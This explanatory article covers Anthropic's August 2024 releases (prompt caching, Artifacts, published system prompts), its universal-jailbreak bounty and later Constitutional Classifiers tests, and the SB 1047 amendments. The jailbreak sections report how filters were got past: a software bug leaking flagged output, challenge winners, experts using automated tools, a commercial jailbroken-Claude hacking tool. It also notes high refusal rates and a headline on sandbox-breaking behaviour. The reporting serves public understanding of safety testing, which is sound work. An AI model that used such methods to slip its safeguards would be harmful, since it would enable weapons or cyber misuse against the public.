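# Anthropic in August 2024: the jailbreak bounty, the product releases and the SB 1047 letter

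## Prompt caching, Artifacts and the published system prompts

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. It makes Claude, a family of AI models and the chatbot built on them. In August 2024 the company offered a bounty to people who could break Claude's safeguards, released two product features and published the standing instructions it gives the chatbot. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wrote to the governor of California about SB 1047, a state bill on catastrophic risks from the most expensive AI models.

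Amodei and six other senior staff left OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic early the next year. By the spring of 2024 it had about 500 employees and more than $7 billion from investors including Amazon and Google, according to *Inside Anthropic*, by the TIME journalist Billy Perrigo. It was still the smallest of the companies building the most advanced models, and the most openly committed to safety. Amodei justified building such models by arguing that their dangers are "an empirical question", which Anthropic could answer only by making powerful systems and studying them. He also hoped that a cautious competitor would draw its rivals into a "race to the top" on safety. Some critics replied that every new Claude model added to the competitive pressure he was worried about.

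Anthropic expressed that caution most firmly in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in force since 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) defined a catastrophe as devastation directly caused by an AI model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy sorted models into safety levels. A level 2 model shows early signs of dangerous abilities but is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or has some low-level ability to act autonomously. Anthropic promised to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for the level they had reached. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the June 2024 announcement of Anthropic's strongest model that summer, placed the model at level 2.

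The policy was voluntary. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, told Perrigo that such a process "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive". He said governments now had to build the regulation around it.

The events of the month, in order:

- **8 August:** Anthropic opens a bounty for universal jailbreaks, inputs that get a model past its safeguards across many topics.
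- **14 August:** It releases prompt caching for developers.
- **21 August:** Amodei writes to Governor Gavin Newsom about SB 1047.
- **26 August:** Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompts, the instructions it places before each conversation in the Claude apps.
- **27 August:** It makes Artifacts available to all users of the apps.
- **29 August:** The US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, announces in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that Anthropic and OpenAI will each give it access to major new models before and after their release.

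### Prompt caching

Developers call Claude from their own software through an interface called the API, and they pay by the token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of one. The model keeps no memory between calls, so an application has to send a book ten times to get ten answers about it, and a chatbot has to resend the whole conversation with each new message.

All that repetition costs time and money because the model must process everything it receives before it can begin to answer. For each token it computes sets of numbers, called keys and values, and it consults those numbers when it works on the tokens that follow. Without caching, the servers discard the results after the answer and the model computes them afresh on the next call. With caching, the servers hold on to them. Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the developer documentation as it stood in December 2026, gives the procedure:

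1. The developer marks the point up to which the prompt will stay the same, for instance the end of the book.
2. The server computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of everything up to that mark, and looks for the same fingerprint among recent requests from the same organisation.
3. If it finds none, the model processes the whole prompt, and the server keeps the keys and values for the marked part in memory.
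4. If it finds one, the server loads the stored numbers and the model processes only the text after the mark, usually a new question.

Caching does not change the answer, but it limits how developers can arrange their prompts because the server can reuse only an unbroken, unchanged beginning. A token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it and none of the tokens after it. Adding a new question at the end therefore leaves the numbers for the book intact, while changing a word on the first page alters the numbers for every page that follows. Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a separate guide for users of its programming tool Claude Code, explains that single files or segments from the middle of a prompt therefore cannot be cached on their own. A common mistake is to put the current time inside the marked part. This changes the fingerprint on every request, so the developer pays to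 store the text each time without ever reusing it.

The programmer Simon Willison (2024) reported in *Prompt caching with Claude*, on the day of the August 2024 release, that a cached prompt lasted five minutes and that each use restarted the clock. The clock starts when a request begins, so an answer that takes four minutes to write leaves about one minute to send the next question. Five minutes is still the default, but Anthropic has since added a one-hour option at a higher price.

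Anthropic's announcement, *Prompt caching with Claude* (2024), gave the original prices. Writing text to the cache cost 125% of the model's ordinary input price, and reading it back cost 10%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had an input price of $3 per million tokens, a write cost $3.75 per million and a read cost $0.30.

Suppose someone asks ten questions about a book of 100,000 tokens. Without caching, processing the book costs $0.30 per question, or $3.00 in total. With caching, it costs $0.375 for the first question and $0.03 for each of the other nine, or $0.645 in total. Caching costs more for a single question but saves money by the second, when the total is $0.405 instead of $0.60. The questions and answers themselves cost the same either way.

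The calculation holds only if the questions come quickly. Someone who waits ten minutes after each answer would pay the write price every time, $3.75 in all, and would spend less without caching. Anthropic advertised savings of "up to 90%", which is the discount on cache reads. Ten quick questions save 78.5%, and the saving approaches 90% as the number of questions grows.

Anthropic also published three measured cases. The waiting time is the time until the first token of the answer.

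| Case | Wait without caching | Wait with caching | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a 100,000-token book | 11.5 s | 2.4 s (−79%) | −90% |
| A 10,000-token prompt full of worked examples | 1.6 s | 1.1 s (−31%) | −86% |
| A ten-turn conversation with a 5,000-token system prompt | about 10 s | about 2.5 s (−75%) | −53% |

The conversation saved the least because every turn added about 2,100 uncached tokens. Anthropic's announcement opened by saying that caching reduced waiting time by "up to 85%", more than in any of its own examples. A longer prompt might reach that figure, since the book gained much more than the shorter prompt, but Anthropic gave no example of one.

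Willison (2024) noted in *Context caching for Google Gemini* that Google had announced context caching for its Gemini models in May, with a storage charge of $4.50 per million tokens per hour on Gemini 1.5 Pro. At that rate, storing the same book would have cost 45 cents an hour, regardless of how many questions users asked about it. Anthropic charged nothing for storage, so even a single user in a long conversation could benefit from caching. Anthropic's feature left its test phase on 17 December 2024, and reading from the cache has since become cheaper. On Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading public model in December 2026, a read costs 2.5% of the input price, while writing to the five-minute cache still costs 125%.

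### Artifacts

Unlike prompt caching, which was for programmers, Artifacts were for people who use Claude through its website or phone apps. An Artifact is a piece of work that Claude produces in a separate window beside the chat, where the user can view it, ask for changes and see the new version. It may be a document, a flowchart, a drawing or a working web page with buttons and graphs. Anthropic introduced the feature as a preview with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and users had to switch it on from a menu in their profile, according to *Claude Advances the LLM Interface*.

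*How Anthropic built Artifacts* (Willison, 2024) summarises an interview that five Anthropic employees gave to the writer Gergely Orosz. A small team built Artifacts in three months, and the team's biggest problem was finding a safe place to run code that a language model had written. Such code can contain errors or do something malicious, and it runs in the same browser where the user is logged in to Claude.

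The team responded by putting each artifact in an iframe, a web page embedded within another page, with sandbox settings that withhold some of the powers an ordinary page has. The browser runs the frame in its own process, which keeps the code inside it away from the user's Claude session. A content security policy, in effect a list of the addresses a page may contact, limits what the artifact can send to or fetch from the internet. These restrictions also make artifacts somewhat less useful because, as Willison has pointed out, they limit access to the browser's local storage and to outside services.

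On 27 August Anthropic removed the preview switch for Artifacts. *Artifacts are now generally available* announced the feature for everyone on the Free, Pro and Team plans and in the iPhone and Android apps. Users had by then made tens of millions of artifacts. People on the Free and Pro plans could also publish theirs for strangers to open and "remix" (adapt with Claude's help), while Team customers could share them with colleagues inside a project. Publishing made the isolation matter more, because anyone who opens a stranger's artifact is running code that quite possibly no human has read.

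### The system prompts

The Decoder's *Anthropic reveals some of Claude's secret sauce* said that chatbot companies usually treat their system prompts as trade secrets, and noted that OpenAI had not disclosed its own. People sometimes extracted the prompts with trick questions. Anthropic had already been more open than most companies. Amanda Askell, one of its researchers, had posted and explained an earlier Claude prompt in March 2024.

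On 26 August, Anthropic published the system prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku in its public documentation, each dated 12 July 2024. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models’ behavior* reproduces a post in which Alex Albert, Anthropic's head of developer relations, promised to log later changes in the documentation.

The prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most detailed. Its first lines supplied the current date and the date of the model's knowledge, April 2024. Claude was to answer questions about later events as "a highly informed individual in April 2024" would, in the wording preserved by PromptHub's *Anthropic* (2024), an unofficial copy. The passages that drew most comment are in Willison (2024), in *Anthropic Release Notes*:

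- **Contested topics.** Claude should help with tasks that express widely held views, whatever its own. It should give careful information on controversial subjects without labelling them sensitive and "without claiming to be presenting objective facts".
- **Faces.** Claude should respond "as if it is completely face blind". If a user names the person in a photograph, Claude may talk about the named person but may not confirm that the photograph shows them.
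- **Filler.** Claude should not open with "Certainly!", "Of course!", "Absolutely!" or similar, and the word "Certainly" gets a prohibition of its own.

Willison took lines like the last as hints of annoying habits in the underlying model that Anthropic had tried to correct. That seems right. The system prompts record what Anthropic asked of Claude in July 2024, but only tests of Claude's behaviour could show whether it complied.

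The published prompts applied only to the website and the phone apps, and developers who used Claude through the API got the model without them. Willison wondered whether Claude might therefore be better with faces through the API than he had thought.

A system prompt is also only one of several things that shape an answer. Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy listed two others: training the model to refuse harmful requests, and using a separate classifier model to check what users write and what Claude replies. The system prompts published in August gave no information about either. They would explain why Claude declined to name a person in a photograph, but would be much less help in understanding why it refused a chemistry question.

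Outside researchers noticed within days that the published prompts also omitted the instructions that govern Artifacts. Anthropic's explanation, in VentureBeat's *Anthropic to release system prompts for Artifacts*, was that the feature had not yet reached all users when the prompts came out. It reached them one day later, but the explanation is weak because people had already made tens of millions of artifacts during the preview. A spokesperson promised more detail in the coming weeks, "including information about Artifacts".

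Nine months later, the published prompts still lacked the Artifacts instructions. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, compared the official text with a leaked copy and found that Anthropic had left out the descriptions of Claude's tools. The web search instructions alone were 6,471 tokens long. The leaked section on Artifacts included the design principles Claude should follow and the software libraries it could use, which is information a user would want. Willison was disappointed by the omission but credited Anthropic for what it did publish.

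Albert's promise to log changes has held up better. In late 2026 Anthropic was still publishing the prompts, including old versions, with a page for each model. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic's Indonesian-language page for that model, contains a prompt dated 9 November 2026. The prompt is thousands of words long and has long passages on child safety, self-harm and political even-handedness that have no counterpart in the 2024 excerpts. The forbidden words are now "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". The prompt also names several warnings that Anthropic may send Claude when a classifier fires, but it does not give the rules the classifiers use.

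Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, tracks these revisions and noticed that the current date had moved from the second sentence in July 2024 to a few lines from the end. He thought this made sense for caching, since everything before the date can then stay the same between conversations. He also found that the published text still omits part of the prompt. Claude Fable 5.1's output described blocks of instructions for particular features, including Artifacts, that follow the published text. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, but this one agrees with the 2025 leak. Anthropic's index page, *System prompts*, now calls its contents the "core" prompts, which is fair. Anthropic still has not published the prompts for Claude Code or for Cowork, its desktop tool for office work.

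Other companies have only partly followed Anthropic's example. Elon Musk's company xAI put prompts for its Grok chatbot on the code-sharing site GitHub in May 2025. OpenAI was moving more slowly. In August 2025 Willison found that its GPT-5 model had a hidden prompt even for developers using the API, and he asked for official documentation of its contents.

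## The bounty for universal jailbreaks and what it found

A determined user can sometimes get a model to disregard instructions such as those in Claude's system prompts. In the summer of 2024 Anthropic was also developing a safeguard outside the model, a pair of filters. In its bounty of 8 August, Anthropic invited outsiders to break the new system before its release and offered up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak".

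### What makes a jailbreak universal

Anthropic's August announcement, *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, called a jailbreak universal if it got the model to answer "a defined number of specific harmful questions". *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), in which Anthropic's researchers reported the results, defines one more fully as a way of prompting, possibly automated, that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a particular domain and yields highly detailed, specific harmful information.

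A single bad answer fails this test because nobody can rely on getting another. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* gives the example of a model that reveals credit card information once, in circumstances nobody can repeat. A method that gets one forbidden answer every time but fails on all other questions is a jailbreak, but a narrow one. It is less clear how many topics a universal jailbreak has to cover. The announcement's wording was "a wide range of topics", while the paper's definition requires only one domain, so a method that worked only for chemical weapons could still qualify.

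One report in the bounty looked at first like a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced its success to a bug in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens of an answer after the filter had flagged it. They did not count the report. That is reasonable in a test of the filters, since an attacker who exploits an ordinary software bug has not fooled the model or the filters. But the bug would have been just as useful to a malicious user, and the researchers concluded that companies should test the whole deployed system.

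An attack that gets answers to nine of ten set questions is harder to classify. Anthropic would not have called it universal, because its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers, counted only attacks that got all ten answers. It probably is universal by the definition in the paper, since nine in ten is a vast majority. The payments rose with the number of questions answered, so the attacker would have earned money either way. How useful the attack is in practice depends largely on the tenth answer. The attack is as good as universal if that answer is in a textbook, but the other nine may be of little use if the tenth is the one difficult step.

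Anthropic paid for universal jailbreaks because it was worried about novices. An expert in chemical or biological weapons gains little from a chatbot, but a novice might gain a lot. Novices need help with nearly every step of a long project, and they need a jailbreak that works reliably because they cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. In his letter to Newsom two weeks after the bounty opened, Amodei warned of serious misuse within one to three years.

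A jailbreak's reliability matters more in projects with many steps. If a project has ten independent steps and fails without a good answer to each, an attack that works 60% of the time has about a 0.6% chance of getting through all ten (0.6 to the tenth power). At 90%, the chance is about 35%. Sharma and colleagues used a similar model, with some credit for partial answers, to argue that imperfect jailbreaks lose most of their value in long projects. They called the model illustrative, which is fair because real attackers can try again or look up a missing step elsewhere.

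People can also sell a reusable method. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, reported on a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim, who had built a commercial tool that used jailbroken Claude models to attack computer systems.

### The terms of August 2024

The bounty was invitation-only and ran through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes. Researchers had until 16 August to apply, and Anthropic promised to contact successful applicants in the autumn. It was looking for attacks in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

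Anthropic already had an invitation-only bounty program with HackerOne that paid people for finding safety problems in publicly available models. The new program gave participants access to a safeguard that Anthropic had not yet deployed, so the company could fix flaws before anyone depended on it.

Axios reported that no technology company then had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs. This seems to conflict with the existence of Anthropic's earlier bounty, unless a small private scheme does not count as formal. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, made the narrower claim that earlier bounties had not focused on jailbreaks and that many explicitly excluded them. He also told Axios that there was "broad recognition that all currently deployed models are jailbreakable to some extent".

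### The test of the prototype

Anthropic calls the filters Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which allows a recipe for mustard, for example, but not one for mustard gas. A language model uses the list to write many example questions and answers of both kinds. Anthropic translates and rewords these examples, then trains two classifiers on them. One checks the user's input, and the other checks Claude's answer as it is being written. After every token, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also more innocent conversations.

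The bounty tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 of about 800 applicants, and 183 of them were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the filters at least three times. Participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, all about CBRN weapons, although the announcement had also mentioned cybersecurity. Anthropic estimated that they spent more than 3,000 hours on this over two months. Its central estimate was 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), but this relied partly on participants' own reports and may be too high.

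No participant got answers to all ten questions. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well on a list of relevant points as the answers of a model without safety training. By that standard, nine of the 113 reports contained answers to more than six questions. When Sharma and colleagues required the full level of detail, no report contained answers to more than five, and the best participant reached six only by combining several reports. Anthropic paid out a total of $95,000.

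However, the result depended heavily on which questions Anthropic chose. More than 30 reports included an answer to the easiest question, but only four included an answer to the hardest. If a universal jailbreak has to get answers to all ten, one very hard question is enough to keep the number found at zero.

A language model graded the answers. The researchers found that the most successful reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading rather than in the filters, so those reports' scores probably overstated how much dangerous information participants had obtained. They also acknowledged that the grader had trouble distinguishing general knowledge from usable instructions and could have scored answers too high or too low.

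The company also chose the participants, partly for their "demonstrated ethical judgment". That is sensible when giving people forbidden questions, but it leaves out the people the filters are meant to stop. Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that their participants represented only some possible attackers, but argued that the test favored attackers in other ways: participants knew how the system worked, and most could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. Anthropic also had the UK AI Safety Institute and two companies, Haize Labs and Gray Swan, attack other versions of the prototype.

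A more serious problem for the result is that the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. A filter that refused everything would never be jailbroken, so the high refusal rate makes the prototype's resistance to jailbreaks less impressive. The prototype was also expensive to run, because Anthropic had built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they protected.

### The revised filters and the public challenge

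Anthropic rebuilt the classifiers from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a longer list of harmless content and new thresholds. It tested this version with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

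The drop from 44% to 0.38% slightly overstates the improvement, because the new version covered only chemical weapons. With the broader rules from the bounty, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic, which is still a very large improvement. But the machine-written prompts could not change in response to the new filters, as human attackers' prompts would.

Anthropic therefore put a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet online from 3 to 10 February 2025 and let anyone attack it, which answered the complaint about hand-picked participants. The test had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Nearly 14,000 people tried it, and the 339 who passed at least one level spent a combined total of about 3,700 hours on it. On the third day Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

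Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. Another's was borderline because it needed substantial changes for some questions and for parts of the answer to the last one. The other two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, so neither had a universal one. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000.

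If no one breaks a system in a fixed time, it may still be insecure. Anthropic could have reported a perfect defence if the challenge had closed on the fifth evening, but participants broke the system within the next few days.

Anthropic replied that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two respects. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could watch for users who repeatedly triggered them and fix the weakness. The first point is strong for novices, the people a universal jailbreak would help most, but weaker for a group that includes a chemist. The second depends on Anthropic noticing the attack in time.

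### The later bounties

In May 2025 Anthropic opened a second private bounty, offering up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks on CBRN topics (Anthropic, 2025). Participants attacked an updated version of the filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet until 18 May. On 22 May Anthropic moved them to a new programme, still open to applications, on Claude Opus 4. The company was preparing the stricter protections that its scaling policy requires for level 3 models.

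The results probably include those that *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported for the same two models. The researchers compared four systems, using eight CBRN questions for each. They called an attack high-risk if it got the system to answer more than five questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, and universal if it got answers to all eight.

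| System and guarded model | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Universal jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost of the filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter for the whole exchange, Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap filter, then a stronger one, Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
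| Internal probe, then a stronger filter, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

*Cost is relative to the first system.*

Each filter in the older design checked only one side of the conversation, which was a weakness because some answers look harmless without the question. The newer filters compare the two. The final system also uses a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that Claude computes internally as it writes. The probe needs almost no extra computing because Claude has already produced those numbers. It checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the system's extra computing at about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the early 2025 version.

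The savings in compute are clear, but the gains in security are harder to judge because five, two and one high-risk attacks are too few to rank the three newer systems. The counts of zero universal jailbreaks also need qualification. Participants in the bounty found none in the third system after 569,000 attempts, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. I know of no better evidence for the objection about fixed tests, and it comes from Anthropic itself. The final system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, but the first prototype was attacked for far longer.

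In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters against cyberattacks as well. A public bounty before the launch drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours, according to the security news site SC Media. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but they found two that worked only on particular, simpler tasks. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions produced none, though some of Anthropic's outside testers found a handful of jailbreaks.

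Within days, the distinction between narrow and universal jailbreaks was part of a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and on 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check nationalities, so it suspended access for everyone. The company objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) was harsher, saying that users had bypassed the restriction almost immediately. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic rejected one such public claim, saying that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general,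 public information.

Anthropic expected someone to find a universal jailbreak for the filters eventually. It aimed to make finding one difficult and to catch successful attacks through monitoring, for which it kept customer data for 30 days. With this approach, Anthropic largely conceded the objection about fixed tests and made much of its case for safety depend on monitoring, which outsiders cannot test as easily as a filter.

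The government lifted the order on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but raised more false alarms in routine programming, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company also opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, whether or not they were universal. In July Anthropic proposed a severity scale from 0 to 4 that counts breadth as one of four factors. The other three are how much the attacker gains over existing tools, how easily the method can be turned into an attack and how easily it can be obtained. On such a scale, an attack that answers nine questions out of ten is no longer excluded for missing one.

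Anthropic has since reduced the number of requests it blocks. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reported a cut of about 85% in biology blocks in August. In November, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 had blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic described its safeguards as equally strong. Fewer blocks can mean more accurate filters or looser ones, and the June bounty results cannot show which, because participants attacked the earlier version.

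## Penalties before harm or liability after it: how SB 1047 was amended

Anthropic decided for itself how strict to make the filters, whom to let attack them and when to release the model. SB 1047 would have turned some precautions of this kind into legal duties for companies that train the most expensive models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced the bill in February 2024. Anthropic shared the bill's main aim but objected to letting the state punish a developer for poor precautions before they had led to any harm.

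### The bill in July 2024

The bill applied only to "covered models". The 3 July version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) defined these as models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetical operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained the finished model further) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations became the developer of a new covered model. In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the main threshold was roughly ten times the computing power behind any existing model, which meant that the bill's rules were mainly for models nobody had yet built.

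The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", which fell into four groups:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it
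- other grave harms of comparable severity

Harm from information that people could get elsewhere did not count.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to write and implement a safety and security protocol (SSP). The SSP had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. The bill clarified this phrase only by stating that it did not mean full or practical certainty. The SSP also had to describe the tests the developer would rely on, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and the conditions under which it would shut the model down.

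Other duties applied after training. A developer could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk, and it had 72 hours to report a safety incident. Each year a senior officer had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and from 2028 the developer had to hire an independent auditor.

A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have received the SSPs and certifications, advised the Attorney General on possible violations and issued guidance that developers had to "consider". From 2027 it could also have changed the computing threshold, but not the $100 million threshold.

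The Attorney General could sue over any violation, even if no one had been hurt, and ask for a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for later violations. For a model that had just passed the $100 million threshold, that meant up to $10 million and then up to $30 million. Courts could order a developer to shut down or delete a model only if it had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The "pre-harm enforcement" that Anthropic objected to therefore consisted largely of fines.

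### Anthropic's argument for deterrence

On 23 July Anthropic wrote a "Support if Amended" letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly's appropriations committee. Anthropic (2024) opposed the bill as it stood but promised to support it if the legislature made all the changes the company proposed. If the legislature made only some of them, Anthropic "may or may not" support the result.

Like Wiener, Anthropic expected AI models to become capable of catastrophic harm in the near future, and it did not believe that private companies had adequate incentives to manage the risk. It also agreed that asking for an SSP was reasonable, since its own Responsible Scaling Policy was much the same kind of document. They disagreed over who should decide what an SSP contains.

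Anthropic's first premise was that nobody yet knew the best way to prevent an AI catastrophe. It compared scaling policies to "wet clay". Its leaders, including Amodei, had spent months drafting Anthropic's own policy, and the company still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch.

From this it inferred that a new agency might well prescribe the wrong things. The Frontier Model Division would have had a broad and vague mandate, and no experience of building the most advanced models. Its rules could have been expensive without preventing much, or could have fixed poor practices in place for years. Developers, on the other hand, knew their own systems best and could change their precautions as they learned. Anthropic therefore proposed that the law should work as follows:

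1. Every developer of a model that costs more than $100 million to train must publish an SSP, but the developer decides what is in it.
2. Before any harm occurs, the state mainly enforces honesty. It can act if a developer fails to publish or implement its SSP, or makes false statements about it.
3. If a catastrophe occurs and a poor SSP materially contributed to it, the developer shares liability, even if someone else misused the model.

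Anthropic called this a deterrence approach and regarded the third point as its core. The company argued that courts would rightly not blame a laptop maker if a terrorist used one of its laptops to plan an attack, because the maker has no realistic way to prevent that. A model developer, by contrast, can at least in principle train a model to refuse to help. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic uses of their models and take reasonable measures against them.

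The comparison is a good one, and striking from a model developer because it supports holding companies like Anthropic liable. But part of that liability already existed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) noted in its analysis of the bill that the state's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Nathan Calvin, who helped shape SB 1047, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the common law has no exemption for harm caused by a computer. Anthropic acknowledged that its proposal mostly strengthened and clarified existing law. The main addition was the SSP, a public document that a court could compare with the developer's conduct and other companies' practices.

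### Objections to the premises

The first premise is hard to dispute, because Anthropic's own prototype filters blocked far too many harmless requests, and a law requiring developers to install them would have been bad.

The inference about the agency is weaker. Developers had to consider the Division's guidance but did not have to follow it. *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill regulated the structure of a developer's tests and left the details open. A company that thought the guidance was mistaken could also have taken better precautions of its own. Still, Anthropic had some reason to worry, because a developer that ignored official guidance would have had a difficult time in court. The duty to consider the guidance might therefore have become a duty to follow it in practice.

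Developers know the most about their systems, but they also gain the most from a lenient view of the risks. The Assembly committee opened its analysis with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned of "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Anthropic had conceded much the same point, and it relied on liability to correct those incentives.

Liability cannot do this if the company cannot pay. A commenter on the LessWrong post imagined a developer worth $5 billion. If its model causes $1 billion of damage, the developer can pay, and it has good reason to be careful. If the damage is $400 billion, the developer can pay at most 1.25% of it, and it ignores the other $395 billion when deciding how careful to be.

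Suppose this developer could spend $100 million on precautions that reduce the chance of the larger catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The precautions would save society an expected $2 billion (0.5% of $400 billion). They would save the developer only $25 million (0.5% of the $5 billion it could lose), so a developer interested only in money would not take them.

The commenter proposed penalising the risk itself, as regulators do when they fine nuclear power plants for unsafe practices that have not led to an accident. This supports enforcement before harm occurs, but not necessarily fines as small as those in SB 1047. In the example, even if a fine of 10% of the training cost were certain, the precautions would be worth buying only if the model had cost at least $750 million to train. Another commenter preferred compulsory insurance, provided that insurers could price the risk accurately and that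 the catastrophe would not bankrupt them. Anthropic did not propose this, and the bill did not include it.

Some harms also cannot be undone, however much the developer can pay. The LessWrong post objected that Anthropic's changes would remove the bill's main means of preventing catastrophes in advance. The Assembly committee quoted a similar warning from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that regulation would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harm.

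Anthropic's proposal partly answered this objection. It let the state act before harm against "imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety", though this would help only if someone noticed the danger in time. Anthropic also expected developers with "skin in the game" to adopt the precautions most likely to work. That assumes the threat of liability is large enough to matter, which the example of the $5 billion company calls into question. Anthropic did not discuss what should happen when a developer cannot pay.

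Under Anthropic's proposal, courts would largely have decided whether an SSP was good enough, after harm had occurred. According to the LessWrong post, courts are less open to capture by industry than an agency, but almost certain to lack technical experts. Courts would also have had to judge an SSP against industry practice, so a weak one would have looked normal if every developer's SSP were weak.

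### The amendments of 15 August

Wiener announced his amendments on 15 August. According to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, he said he had accepted a number of "very reasonable" proposals, but not everything Anthropic had asked for. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the text the California Legislature passed at the end of the month.

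| Anthropic's request | Granted? | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes | An existing agency takes over some of its powers |
| Remove the penalty of perjury | Yes | A signed statement of compliance replaces the certification |
| Remove uniform pricing rules for models and computing | Yes | No such rules |
| Make the quality of the SSP a factor in judging "reasonable care" | Yes | "Reasonable care" replaces "reasonable assurance", and SSP quality is one of four factors |
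| Publish a redacted SSP instead of filing it with the Division | Yes | Developers publish it, and the Attorney General can see the full version |
| Limit enforcement before harm | Largely | Developers face civil penalties for a poor SSP only after actual harm or in case of imminent risk |
| Stop naming deletion of a model as a remedy | Largely | No mention of deletion, but courts can order any relief they think appropriate |
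| Let developers decide what goes into an SSP | Partly | A list of required contents remains, but developers no longer have to specify exact tests before training |
| Narrow the whistleblower rules | Partly | Contractors can rely on the developer's reporting system, but the broad protections remain |
| Remove customer checks by cloud providers | No | The checks remain |
| Allow 15 days to report safety incidents | No | The limit remains 72 hours |
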